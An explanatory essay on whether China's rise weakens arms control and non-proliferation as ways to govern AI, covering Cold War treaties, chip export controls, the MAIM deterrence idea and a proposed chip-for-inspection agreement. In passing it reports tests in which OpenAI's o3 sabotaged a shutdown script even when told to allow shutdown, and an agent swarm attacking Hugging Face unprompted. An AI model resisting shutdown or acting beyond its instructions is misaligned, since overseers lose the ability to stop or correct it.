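# Whether China's rise undercuts arms control and non-proliferation as ways to govern AI

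## What arms control and non-proliferation are, and what China's rise changes

Arms control and non-proliferation are the two main strategies states have used to try to contain the danger of nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Arms control consists of agreements between rivals to limit the development, possession or use of weapons or military capabilities. Non-proliferation is the effort to stop a capability spreading to states or groups that lack it, through treaties, supply controls or both. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union shaped much of both strategies. The two states were roughly equal in strength, and each could count the other's missiles by satellite.

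Officials and researchers now ask whether the same strategies could govern artificial intelligence (AI), where the leading rivals are the United States and China. China is a rising power with its own aims, is close behind the United States in AI, and has never accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal. Whether that undercuts the two strategies depends a good deal on how they originally worked.

### Arms control as a bargain between rivals

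Arms control can be defined broadly or narrowly. The US Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) defines it broadly, as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. That definition includes a hotline between two capitals, which a narrower one would class as a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. Two people can disagree about whether arms control with China is possible simply because one means a hotline and the other means a cap on weapons.

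The Americans and Soviets began arms control with a hotline, which they set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Limits on their nuclear forces took another decade and came only after the Soviet Union had reached "rough parity" in long-range nuclear forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One was a treaty, a written agreement binding under international law, that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The other froze the number of missile launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it let the United States keep its 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union its 1,618, and capped submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950 respectively.

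The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and abolished a whole class of weapon, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) on the treaty.

In 1991 the two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which cut the long-range arsenals themselves. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each had previously held 10,000 to 12,000 warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington. The treaty's last successor, New START, expired in February 2026.

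Each of these agreements relied on verification, the means by which a party checks that the others keep their word, rather than on trust. For SALT, the two sides used national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and intelligence) to check compliance without entering each other's territory. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's checks, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) singles out as important. NTI credits the later INF Treaty with the first extensive system of on-site inspections and data exchange, and START I added the sharing of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight.

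SALT capped silos and launch tubes, although each side feared the other's warheads, because a satellite can see a silo but not how many warheads sit on the missile inside. This left a large gap in the agreement. It limited neither warhead numbers nor bombers, so each side could fit several warheads to every missile and stay within the rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds the same reliance on visible proxies across the Cold War agreements: negotiators restricted whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. Most proposals for AI treaties also limit a visible proxy for the thing they are meant to control.

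The Congressional Research Service observes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much, and that the talks were often valuable as one of the few channels between the two governments. The deep cuts came as the rivalry was ending. The nuclear record therefore gives only moderate support to the idea that arms control restrains a rival at the height of competition, even one like the Soviet Union.

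### Non-proliferation as a division between haves and have-nots

Arms control limits states that already have a weapon. Non-proliferation keeps others from getting it, and its main instrument is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up the right to build nuclear weapons. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five, in Article VI, to work towards ending the arms race and disarming. All but four of the world's states take part.

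The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections. A state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept full safeguards.

Supplier groups operate alongside the treaty. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods and on the conditions for selling them. Each member then applies the list through its own export controls, which are national rules that require a licence for certain sales abroad or forbid them. The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, does the same for materials that could go into chemical and biological weapons, without any binding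 treaty.

States without nuclear weapons join the NPT by choice and get something in return, whereas supplier groups restrict sales without needing the buyer's consent. China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five members recognised as nuclear-weapon states, and it later joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In AI, however, China is the buyer from whom the United States withholds goods, and nobody has offered it an exchange like the one in the NPT.

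Both strategies also depend on norms, shared expectations about acceptable conduct that may or may not be written into law. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs credits the NPT with helping to make the use of nuclear weapons taboo, and thinks a similar stigma could attach to dangerous uses of AI. CNAS surveyed cases from antiquity to the present and concluded that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War, but have kept to informal, unsigned understandings. On this account, states complied mostly because they expected the other side to answer any violation in kind.

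### The conditions that helped

CNAS argues that restraint on a weapon depends on how desirable and how feasible it is. Desirability is mainly the weapon's military value weighed against the horror or instability it brings. Feasibility includes how clear the rules are, whether states can verify compliance and how many states must agree. Applied to nuclear weapons, this framework suggests that four circumstances helped restraint work as well as it did.

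- **Two main rivals near parity.** A bargain between Washington and Moscow covered most of the world's warheads, and neither had to sign away a place in the front rank to get it. With only two parties, even very complicated rules were workable.
- **Countable objects.** Silos, submarines and bombers are large, slow to build and hard to hide.
- **Few suppliers.** A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only a handful of countries could sell the plant that makes them.
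- **A shared fear of war.** After 1962 both governments had seen how a crisis could run away from them, and both expected to be destroyed if it did.

These circumstances helped, but some of them may not have been necessary. Most states have kept the ban on chemical weapons, even though it has many parties and covers substances that a state can make in secret. They did so because chemical weapons are useful in battle but seldom decisive, so states gave up little by renouncing them. CNAS gives military value more weight than any other factor, and armed forces around the world expect AI to be very valuable.

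### Why AI is hard to control, and why attention falls on chips

AI fits poorly on a list of this kind. CNAS compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which are used throughout the economy. Every soldier can understand a ban on poison gas, but a ban on AI would be closer to a nineteenth-century pledge not to industrialize. There is also no clear line between civilian and military systems. A model that finds errors in a company's software can also find weaknesses in an enemy's, and hospitals and drones both use image recognition.

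AI is also hard to detect because it is software. A guided bomb with an advanced algorithm may look exactly like one without it. Inspectors could in principle examine the code, but a state could change it as soon as they left, and could do so across its whole force far faster than it could build missiles. CNAS therefore considers inspection a weak solution unless engineers find a way to monitor software continuously or to fix the permitted functions in hardware. Inspection also faces the transparency-security trade-off, because access deep enough to prove compliance may expose secrets that a rival can exploit. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem too, but counting missiles revealed less than reading a weapon's code would.

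Governments built nuclear weapons and kept them under guard, but private companies develop most advanced AI. McNamara points out that the US government has less control over these companies and is wary of rules that might end the country's lead. Some companies also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. Once a model is published, governments cannot recall the copies through any agreement.

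The hardware can still be counted. Developers train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, with very large amounts of compute, or processing power, supplied by thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Satellites can photograph these buildings, which are large and need heavy power lines and cooling equipment. The chips come from a narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for the machines that print their finest circuits. Chips are therefore AI's closest equivalent to both the missile silo and the uranium enrichment plant. An arms control agreement could limit how many a country runs in one place, and a supplier could refuse to sell them.

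The United States set a precedent for denying access to chips in 2020, when it cut the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of the American equipment used to make them. CNAS cites the episode as evidence that controlling chokepoints in the supply chain can work. Its paper, which dealt with military uses of AI, came out weeks before the release of ChatGPT and left open whether developers would keep spending so heavily on compute. Their spending has since grown enormously, which makes chips a better target for control than they seemed at the time.

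However, chips are a worse proxy than silos. A silo has one purpose, whereas a data centre may be training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, and these look alike from above. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a compute limit that constrains developers one year may no longer do so a few years later. A finished model is also a file, so someone who copies it gets the result of the training without needing the chips. CNAS also warns that refusing to sell chips may push the customer to build its own industry.

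### Four questions about China

These problems would complicate an agreement between any two countries, and how much China contributes to them is a separate question. China's rise could affect the four tools (treaties, verification, control of supply, and norms) in quite different ways.

China's rise may create a commitment problem for treaties. A state that expects to be stronger in ten years has reason to delay signing, and if it does sign, the other side has reason to doubt that the bargain will last once the balance of power has shifted. The doubt is greater if China is a revisionist power, one that wants to change the international order, than if it is a status quo power, one that is broadly content with it.

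Verification depends on what foreigners can see of Chinese data centres, from orbit or on the ground, and what Beijing would let them see. That has more to do with secrecy than with growth, and a declining China might be just as closed. Supply control depends on industrial capacity, since export controls lose their force against a country that can make the goods itself. A stronger China might ignore norms that others wrote, or it might want to help write them. McNamara thinks AI safety talks with Western governments could appeal to Beijing as a way to gain recognition as an AI superpower.

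The answer need not be the same for all four, and a development that weakens one may help another. If Chinese companies learned to make advanced chips in quantity, export controls would matter much less, but the United States and China would be closer to the kind of parity that preceded SALT. If the controls held and the American lead grew, denial would have succeeded, but Beijing would have less reason to sign any agreement that froze the gap. Evidence that supply controls fail is therefore not by itself evidence that treaties would fail too.

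Five positions dominate the argument. Opponents of AI arms control with China argue that Beijing would not comply, so any agreement would in practice restrain only the United States. Advocates of denial want to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China and use the time gained to stay ahead. A more cautious group of negotiators favours hotlines, notifications and behavioural arms control, which limits what states do with weapons instead of how many they own, because these steps require little trust or inspection. Supporters of a treaty believe that verified limits are worth pursuing even with a rival, because advanced AI is dangerous enough to both countries and chips are easy enough to count. Beijing says that it wants international rules for AI, with the United Nations at the centre, and regards American export controls as an attempt to hold China down.

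## The case that AI arms control with China would be a mistake

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that an AI agreement with China would leave the United States worse off than having no agreement. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the article in July 2026. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

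Opponents of AI arms control with China argue that China's aims conflict with American ones, that it would not keep an agreement the United States kept, and that it is behind in AI and so gains from slowing others down. They also argue that AI is the wrong kind of technology for arms control.

### Conflicting aims

Dodge and Hochberg begin by arguing that China is a revisionist power whose plans for the world order are fundamentally at odds with those of the United States, and that AI is a means of gaining the power to carry them out. Following the strategist Colin Gray, they argue that arms races are about politics, so a limit on weapons leaves the cause of the rivalry untouched and each side will look for a way around it. They also think Washington is too relaxed about the rivalry. They complain that the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 mentions China only twice, and they dismiss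 the claim in its 2026 defence strategy that "a decent peace" with China is possible.

Conflicting aims alone do not show that arms control with China would be a mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about how the world should be run, and they signed SALT anyway. Dodge and Hochberg reply that Cold War arms control was a failure too, because Moscow had an extremely poor record of keeping its treaties. Their argument then depends mainly on whether China would comply with an agreement.

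### Unequal compliance

Dodge and Hochberg argue that an agreement between the two governments to limit the training of advanced models would bind only the United States. American companies would more or less comply because the treaty would have the force of law, while in China the Communist Party would make sure that nobody complied. They see the same pattern in trade, where they say China has used its access to foreign markets while shielding its own, and in the older cases of the Soviet Union and Germany under the Treaty of Versailles.

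A state that cheated on a ban would also keep learning about the banned technology, while a state that complied would stop. Christopher Ford, US assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation from 2018 to 2021, gives a nuclear example in a chapter for Albertson's collection *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment* (2024). He says Russia broke its own moratorium on nuclear testing with secret low-yield tests, while the United States kept to its moratorium and gave up whatever it would have learned from testing. The loss could be greater in AI, where developers learn a great deal by building and running large models.

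Detecting a violation might not help much either. The other parties to Versailles knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to act. Ford describes a milder case, in which American diplomats struggled to persuade Britain, France and Germany that Russia had broken the INF Treaty, because admitting the breach would probably have ended it.

This is the most persuasive part of the case, although the examples are uneven. The victors imposed the Versailles treaty on a defeated Germany, which gave Germans a motive to cheat that a freely negotiated agreement might not. The United States can also lawfully leave a treaty, as it did with the 1972 treaty on missile defences, so one-sided restraint would last only until Washington noticed the cheating and acted on it. But AI moves so fast that even a year of one-sided restraint could be damaging.

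Unequal compliance also has little to do with China's rise. It follows from one-party rule, and a stagnant one-party state would be just as free to break an agreement it had signed.

American officials share the worry about one-sided bargains when it comes to nuclear weapons, but they respond by asking for an agreement that binds both countries. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026), Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno holds that stability requires restraint from both sides, not just the United States. His colleague Christopher Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China, too, has disarmament obligations under Article VI of the NPT, and argued for a new multilateral framework.

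### Slowing the leader

Dodge and Hochberg say China knows it is behind, especially in the most capable models and the hardware that runs them. If an agreement slowed everyone else while China tried to speed up, China would gain.

Critics of arms control with China also expect international bodies to spread the technology those bodies are meant to govern. They cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. The critics think the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing proposed in July 2025, would likewise pass technology to China and its allies while burdening the country leading in AI with rules.

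Whether an agreement would help the country that is behind depends on its terms. If the United States has ten units of compute and China has four, a common ceiling of ten would let China catch up, while a freeze at current holdings would keep China behind as long as both sides complied. The argument that the country behind would gain is therefore strong against a common ceiling, but it applies to a freeze only if China cheats, which is the argument about compliance.

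Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly used the outputs of Western models to train R1, the open-weight model that shook American stock markets in January 2025. If Chinese developers learn from American models, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones somewhat.

This premise would no longer hold if China caught up. It fits poorly with the idea that China's *rise* is the problem, since it implies that a treaty is most dangerous while China is still behind.

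### The wrong kind of thing to count

Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control works by counting objects and capping their number, and that applying it to AI is a "category error", partly because the same model can have both civilian and military uses. Countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and the article holds that none of these is suited to inspections or caps.

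If this is right, it rules out an AI treaty with France as well as one with China. But China makes the problem worse in one respect. Ford, in a State Department paper (2020), describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to break down the barriers between its civilian and military sectors. An inspector in China would therefore have less reason to assume that a commercial laboratory did only commercial work.

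Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and that the ideas came from a conversation with it. That does not make the argument wrong, but the reasoning is loose in places. The section criticizes the American AI plan for treating AI as a weapon to be counted and capped, yet describes the same government as set on winning an economic and technological race. It also says compute is unsuitable for inspections or ceilings, yet recommends strict export controls on everything from cloud services to "the chips already in the wild". A government that cannot locate chips will struggle to enforce either ceilings or export controls. Dodge and Hochberg admit that today's controls leak, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips.

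They do have a good reply, which is that leaks undermine a treaty more than an export ban. An export ban that stops most chips still slows China and leaves the United States free to build as much as it likes, while a treaty that leaked at the same rate would slow the United States too. It is therefore consistent to be pessimistic about treaties and optimistic about export bans. But a treaty might include inspections inside China, which an export ban does not, so leaks in the ban are a poor guide to how much a treaty would leak.

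One can also accept the point about AI and still want other kinds of agreements. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, finds traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual work, and proposes other ways to govern it.

### Ford on revisionist powers

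In his 2024 chapter, Ford offers a more general theory in which the possibility of arms control depends on where two states fall between close friendship and deep hostility. Close friends have no use for arms control; the United States, for example, doesn't need a treaty to limit British weapons. Rivals in the middle fear each other but have just enough trust to make agreements and verify them. Deeply hostile states cannot get arms control, however badly they need it, because neither trusts the other to keep an agreement.

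Ford puts the Soviet Union of 1975 inside the workable zone and Vladimir Putin's Russia outside it. He puts Xi Jinping's China inside it too, but near the edge, close to the Soviet Union in the year Stalin died, because he is not convinced that agreement with Beijing is impossible. He calls these placements notional.

Revisionist powers are a problem for this theory because arms control serves stability, which a determined revisionist does not want. Ford thinks Russia went further and used the treaties against the West. It relied on Western governments to keep their promises while it broke its own, and in 2023 it refused inspections under New START for as long as the United States armed Ukraine.

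The 2020 paper adds that a rising power in particular may find a period of stability useful, because stability protects it from stronger rivals while it gathers strength for a later challenge. Ford interprets Deng Xiaoping's old advice that China should bide its time and hide its capabilities as an example of this reasoning.

This argument ties the danger most closely to China's rise. If Ford is right, a treaty could harm the United States even if China fully complied for ten years, because China wanted ten quiet years. The argument is weaker against an AI treaty today, since Ford himself says that Xi has stopped hiding China's strength and biding his time. A treaty that held back both countries' AI would also hold back one of the main sources of the strength that China is supposed to be gathering.

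Ford agrees with much of what Dodge and Hochberg say about AI. He thinks bans work poorly for fast-changing dual-use technology because nobody can define the banned item without covering too much or too little, and nobody could verify the ban. But he would keep much that they would discard. He calls nuclear arms control indispensable and wants China brought into it. He supports norms of responsible behaviour in areas such as cyberspace, which groups of states would enforce by penalising offenders. He also wants countries with sensitive technology to coordinate their export controls and visa screening.

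Of these, Dodge and Hochberg support only the controls on technology. They call multilateral AI governance "a diversion at best" and want the United States to act on its own authority and pressure its allies.

Dodge and Hochberg also differ from Ford about the purpose of the pressure. Their article proposes denying China the technology, with no negotiation to follow. Ford thinks that strength can persuade a hostile rival to negotiate. He cites the INF Treaty, which Moscow found attractive after it had deployed new missiles aimed at Europe and NATO had answered with its own. If the talks fail, he adds, at least the counter-deployment has restored the balance. He was still looking for ways to revive arms control in *Leveraging Strength into Peace* (2024), a talk to members of Congress. In 2020, however, he doubted that Beijing would accept either negotiated limits or effective codes of conduct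 on advanced technology, so he disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg less about AI than about nuclear weapons.

### Would China sign a treaty in order to break it?

Dodge and Hochberg say that China has "a strong preference" for AI arms control, and that the chance of a treaty actually limiting the most advanced work of autocratic states is "essentially zero". Both claims can be true, because a government that means to cheat can be keen to sign a treaty as long as it could evade the limits.

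The evidence fits this prediction only in part. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a promise that is easy to make and very hard to check. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) reports that a Chinese government white paper has since extended the country's arms control agenda to AI, with only selective transparency.

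The theory fits nuclear weapons less well. China had far fewer warheads than the United States, so by Dodge and Hochberg's reasoning it should have been eager to sign a nuclear treaty and cheat while the United States complied. Instead it has repeatedly rejected American overtures, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon still sees "no appetite" in Beijing for talks.

Beijing may have stayed out because it expected inspections to work, or because it takes signed limits seriously enough to avoid the ones it dislikes. Neither explanation supports the case against a treaty. If the prospect of inspection keeps a country that would cheat from signing, Washington can protect itself by insisting on strict inspection. China would then either refuse, and the United States would have conceded nothing, or accept, and the United States could check its compliance. The harm that Dodge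 and Hochberg fear comes from Washington signing a treaty with weak verification.

They rule this out by saying that verification is impossible with AI. Their case is mostly about China, but it depends heavily on this claim about AI. If inspectors or intelligence agencies could detect a large violation, the case would only be a warning against bad treaties, which would still be useful but which few supporters of a treaty would dispute.

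### The facts on which the case depends

Besides verification, the case depends heavily on whether China would comply with an agreement it had signed. Dodge and Hochberg infer from China's conduct in trade and the nature of its government that it intends to cheat on AI, but they cite no document showing this. They do not examine China's record on arms control treaties, which is better evidence. They mention Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. The campaign shows a willingness to use AI against other countries, but it broke no AI treaty because none existed.

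The case also assumes that losing the AI race is more dangerous than taking part in it. Dodge and Hochberg recommend going "as quickly as possible". Yet they also describe 2025 tests by the research group Palisade, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", but do not consider whether building them faster adds to the danger, or whether Beijing might have the same fear. The scenarios were artificial, so the tests prove little, but a shared fear of this sort is part of why Washington and Moscow negotiated after 1962.

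Finally, the United States needs a lead that it can keep without China's cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg say that independent estimates give the West's hold on the supply chain a half-life of five to ten years, and that good policy could make it ten. They cite two works from 2022 and two from 2024. Counted from 2022, a five-year half-life would end in 2027.

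## The case for denying China the means and keeping the lead

If Washington cannot trust Beijing to honor an AI treaty, it can still try to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, which does not require Beijing's consent. Advocates of denial therefore think China's rise weakens the case for arms control but strengthens the case for non-proliferation.

People who call for non-proliferation in AI can mean three different things, and China's role differs in each. Some want the United States and its allies to withhold chips and equipment to keep China behind. Others want the great powers, including China, to jointly keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. A few want a club that sells chips only to countries that accept inspection, and China could in principle join it.

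### Denial aimed at China

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues both for denying China the means to develop advanced AI and for slowing AI development. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so stands to gain from restrictions on them. He gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and he thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

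He does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take longer over making each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
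3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits how far democracies can go with the second step. Amodei acknowledges this, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). If American companies are seven months ahead and China keeps up its pace, they can spend at most seven months on extra safety work before China catches up. Amodei therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" to give them "breathing room" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). On this reasoning, denying China the means gives democracies time to slow down. He considers a global agreement to pause unlikely, so his plan cannot depend on one.

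To preserve the lead, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wants to stop unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has argued that closing these gaps might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Amodei gave more details of the slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. He also says Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He still rejects a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

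How much American companies could slow down without losing their lead depends on why China is so close behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. They distil American models, copy efficiency gains that others have already proven and read about promising techniques. If American companies withheld new models for another six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from during that time, and the gap might hardly change.

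Limiting American companies' compute would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts it would erase it. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its compute falls back by less than a third of a step.

This is a good answer to the assumption that China gains a month for every month America delays, but it applies better to some kinds of delay than to others. Amodei proposes that a company wait before building a successor to its new model. If the company sold the new model to the public during the wait, Chinese developers could learn from it and the lead would shrink. A 90-day wait is nearly half of a lead of six or seven months, and there would be another wait for the next model.

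Denial may also undermine the third step. Amodei wants Beijing to coordinate on safety while Washington keeps it as far behind as possible, so Chinese leaders may conclude that the talks are a trap to keep China permanently behind. China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's essay within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic replies that a large lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Ford makes a similar argument from the INF Treaty, but NATO was willing to remove its own missiles in exchange. Chip controls could work the same way only if Washington were willing to relax them in return for limits it could verify. Controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to negotiate. Amodei could accept that outcome more easily than a treaty supporter could, because a large enough lead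 would let democracies slow down without China's agreement.

China can also retaliate. President Trump attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown but shares his aim of keeping China behind, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. His administration has still held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation. The main difficulty is that Beijing could restrict exports of the rare earths used in guided missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components. China's rise therefore makes denial both more attractive to Washington and riskier.

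### Denial shared with China

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had already argued that China would sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. Their strategy consists of deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness, and China poses a different problem for each.

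Deterrence is a way to deal with China as a rival that the United States cannot safely outrun. Suppose that one country is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Everyone is in danger if that country loses control of the system, and it may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Its rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and they can probably do so because a huge data centre is easy to find and hard to protect. A country that understands this will not try for a monopoly, since it expects its rivals to stop the project before it is finished.

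Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe how a rival could escalate from spying to secretly tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, and then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. Further steps are missile strikes on data centres and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. A buried data centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and it would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

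They argue that this situation already exists without any treaty, and they expect a treaty without verification or a threat of force behind it to fail. They also criticise a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They argue that satellites would detect the project, that many of the best researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that Beijing would not wait for the result.

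Amodei therefore disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about how large a lead is safe. He wants the largest possible lead, while they think superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The two views are compatible if the leading country visibly uses its lead to slow down, because its rival then has less to fear. But China would have to trust what the United States said about how it meant to use the lead, or be allowed to verify it.

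The strategy treats China as a partner in non-proliferation, which targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They fear that AI could help a similar group design a disease, or attack power and water systems whose operators leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. Every government has an interest in preventing such attacks, just as rival powers have an interest in keeping enriched uranium away from terrorists.

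Supporters of this approach would treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also estimate its position from the time signals take to reach it, and switch itself off in an unauthorised country. Developers would guard their models against theft and train them to refuse dangerous requests.

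But the same measures also work against China. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate smuggling with a facility in Singapore that sends its chips on to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, supports an American bill to require location checks on chips. The fund's argument for the bill is about China, to which it says smugglers diverted an estimated 140,000 advanced chips in 2024. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that a tracking system promoted this way was mainly aimed at terrorists.

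Yet shared denial would be hard without Beijing. Chinese companies publish capable open-weight models, and American controls could not keep these from terrorists. The better Chinese AI becomes, the more Washington needs China to restrict supply too. Washington and Moscow were rivals, but they drafted the NPT together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat China as an economic and military competitor in their section on competitiveness. They want the United States to make advanced chips at home, because most now come from Taiwan, which China could attack or blockade. They also want the United States to adopt AI-enabled weapons and attract foreign AI scientists, and none of these measures requires China to fall behind.

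Threats of sabotage could escalate into war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments can reduce the danger as nuclear rivals did. Each would make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and prefer cyberattacks to missiles. The strategy starts from doubts about treaties, but it also needs something close to arms control. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections, so that data centres running only consumer services were not attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it was complying, which would ease the transparency-security trade-off. They also want an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, much as the 1972 treaty restricted missile defences.

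The reply is reasonable for open attacks but weaker for secret ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, yet they also value cyberattacks that leave few signs, since training runs often go wrong by themselves. A government whose training run failed might blame a rival for an ordinary bug, or mistake an attack for a bug and so not be deterred.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI development offers no signal as unmistakable as a missile launch. The main path to a monopoly they describe is fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research that AI merely assists. Amodei's account of the past year suggests that developers are moving gradually from assisted to autonomous research, with no obvious point at which a rival should act. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s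 but did not, even though a first bomb test is a much clearer line than anything in AI.

### A club that trades chips for inspection

Neither Amodei's controls nor the threat of sabotage offers China anything for accepting inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an arrangement that would. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls it the Secure Chips Agreement. It would work roughly as follows:

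1. Each member regulates the largest training runs at home. Developers tell the government before they start one, and later submit an assessment of its risks. The threshold in 2024 was about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.
2. An International AI Agency turns these national rules into common safeguards and checks that members follow them. It begins with published documents and remote monitoring, and may eventually send auditors into the largest data centres.
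3. Members track the most advanced chips in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, including TSMC and the chip designer Nvidia. Auditors check a random sample. Later chips might confirm their own location, or stop working unless a supplier keeps renewing permission.
4. Members sell large quantities of these chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant.

A non-member could still buy ordinary chips, since the agreement would cover less than 1% of even the high-end ones, but it would lose access to each new generation of the best AI chips. These become outdated so quickly that a stockpile would not help for long, and a country without new supplies would soon be unable to compete at the frontier. It could regain access by complying with the agreement.

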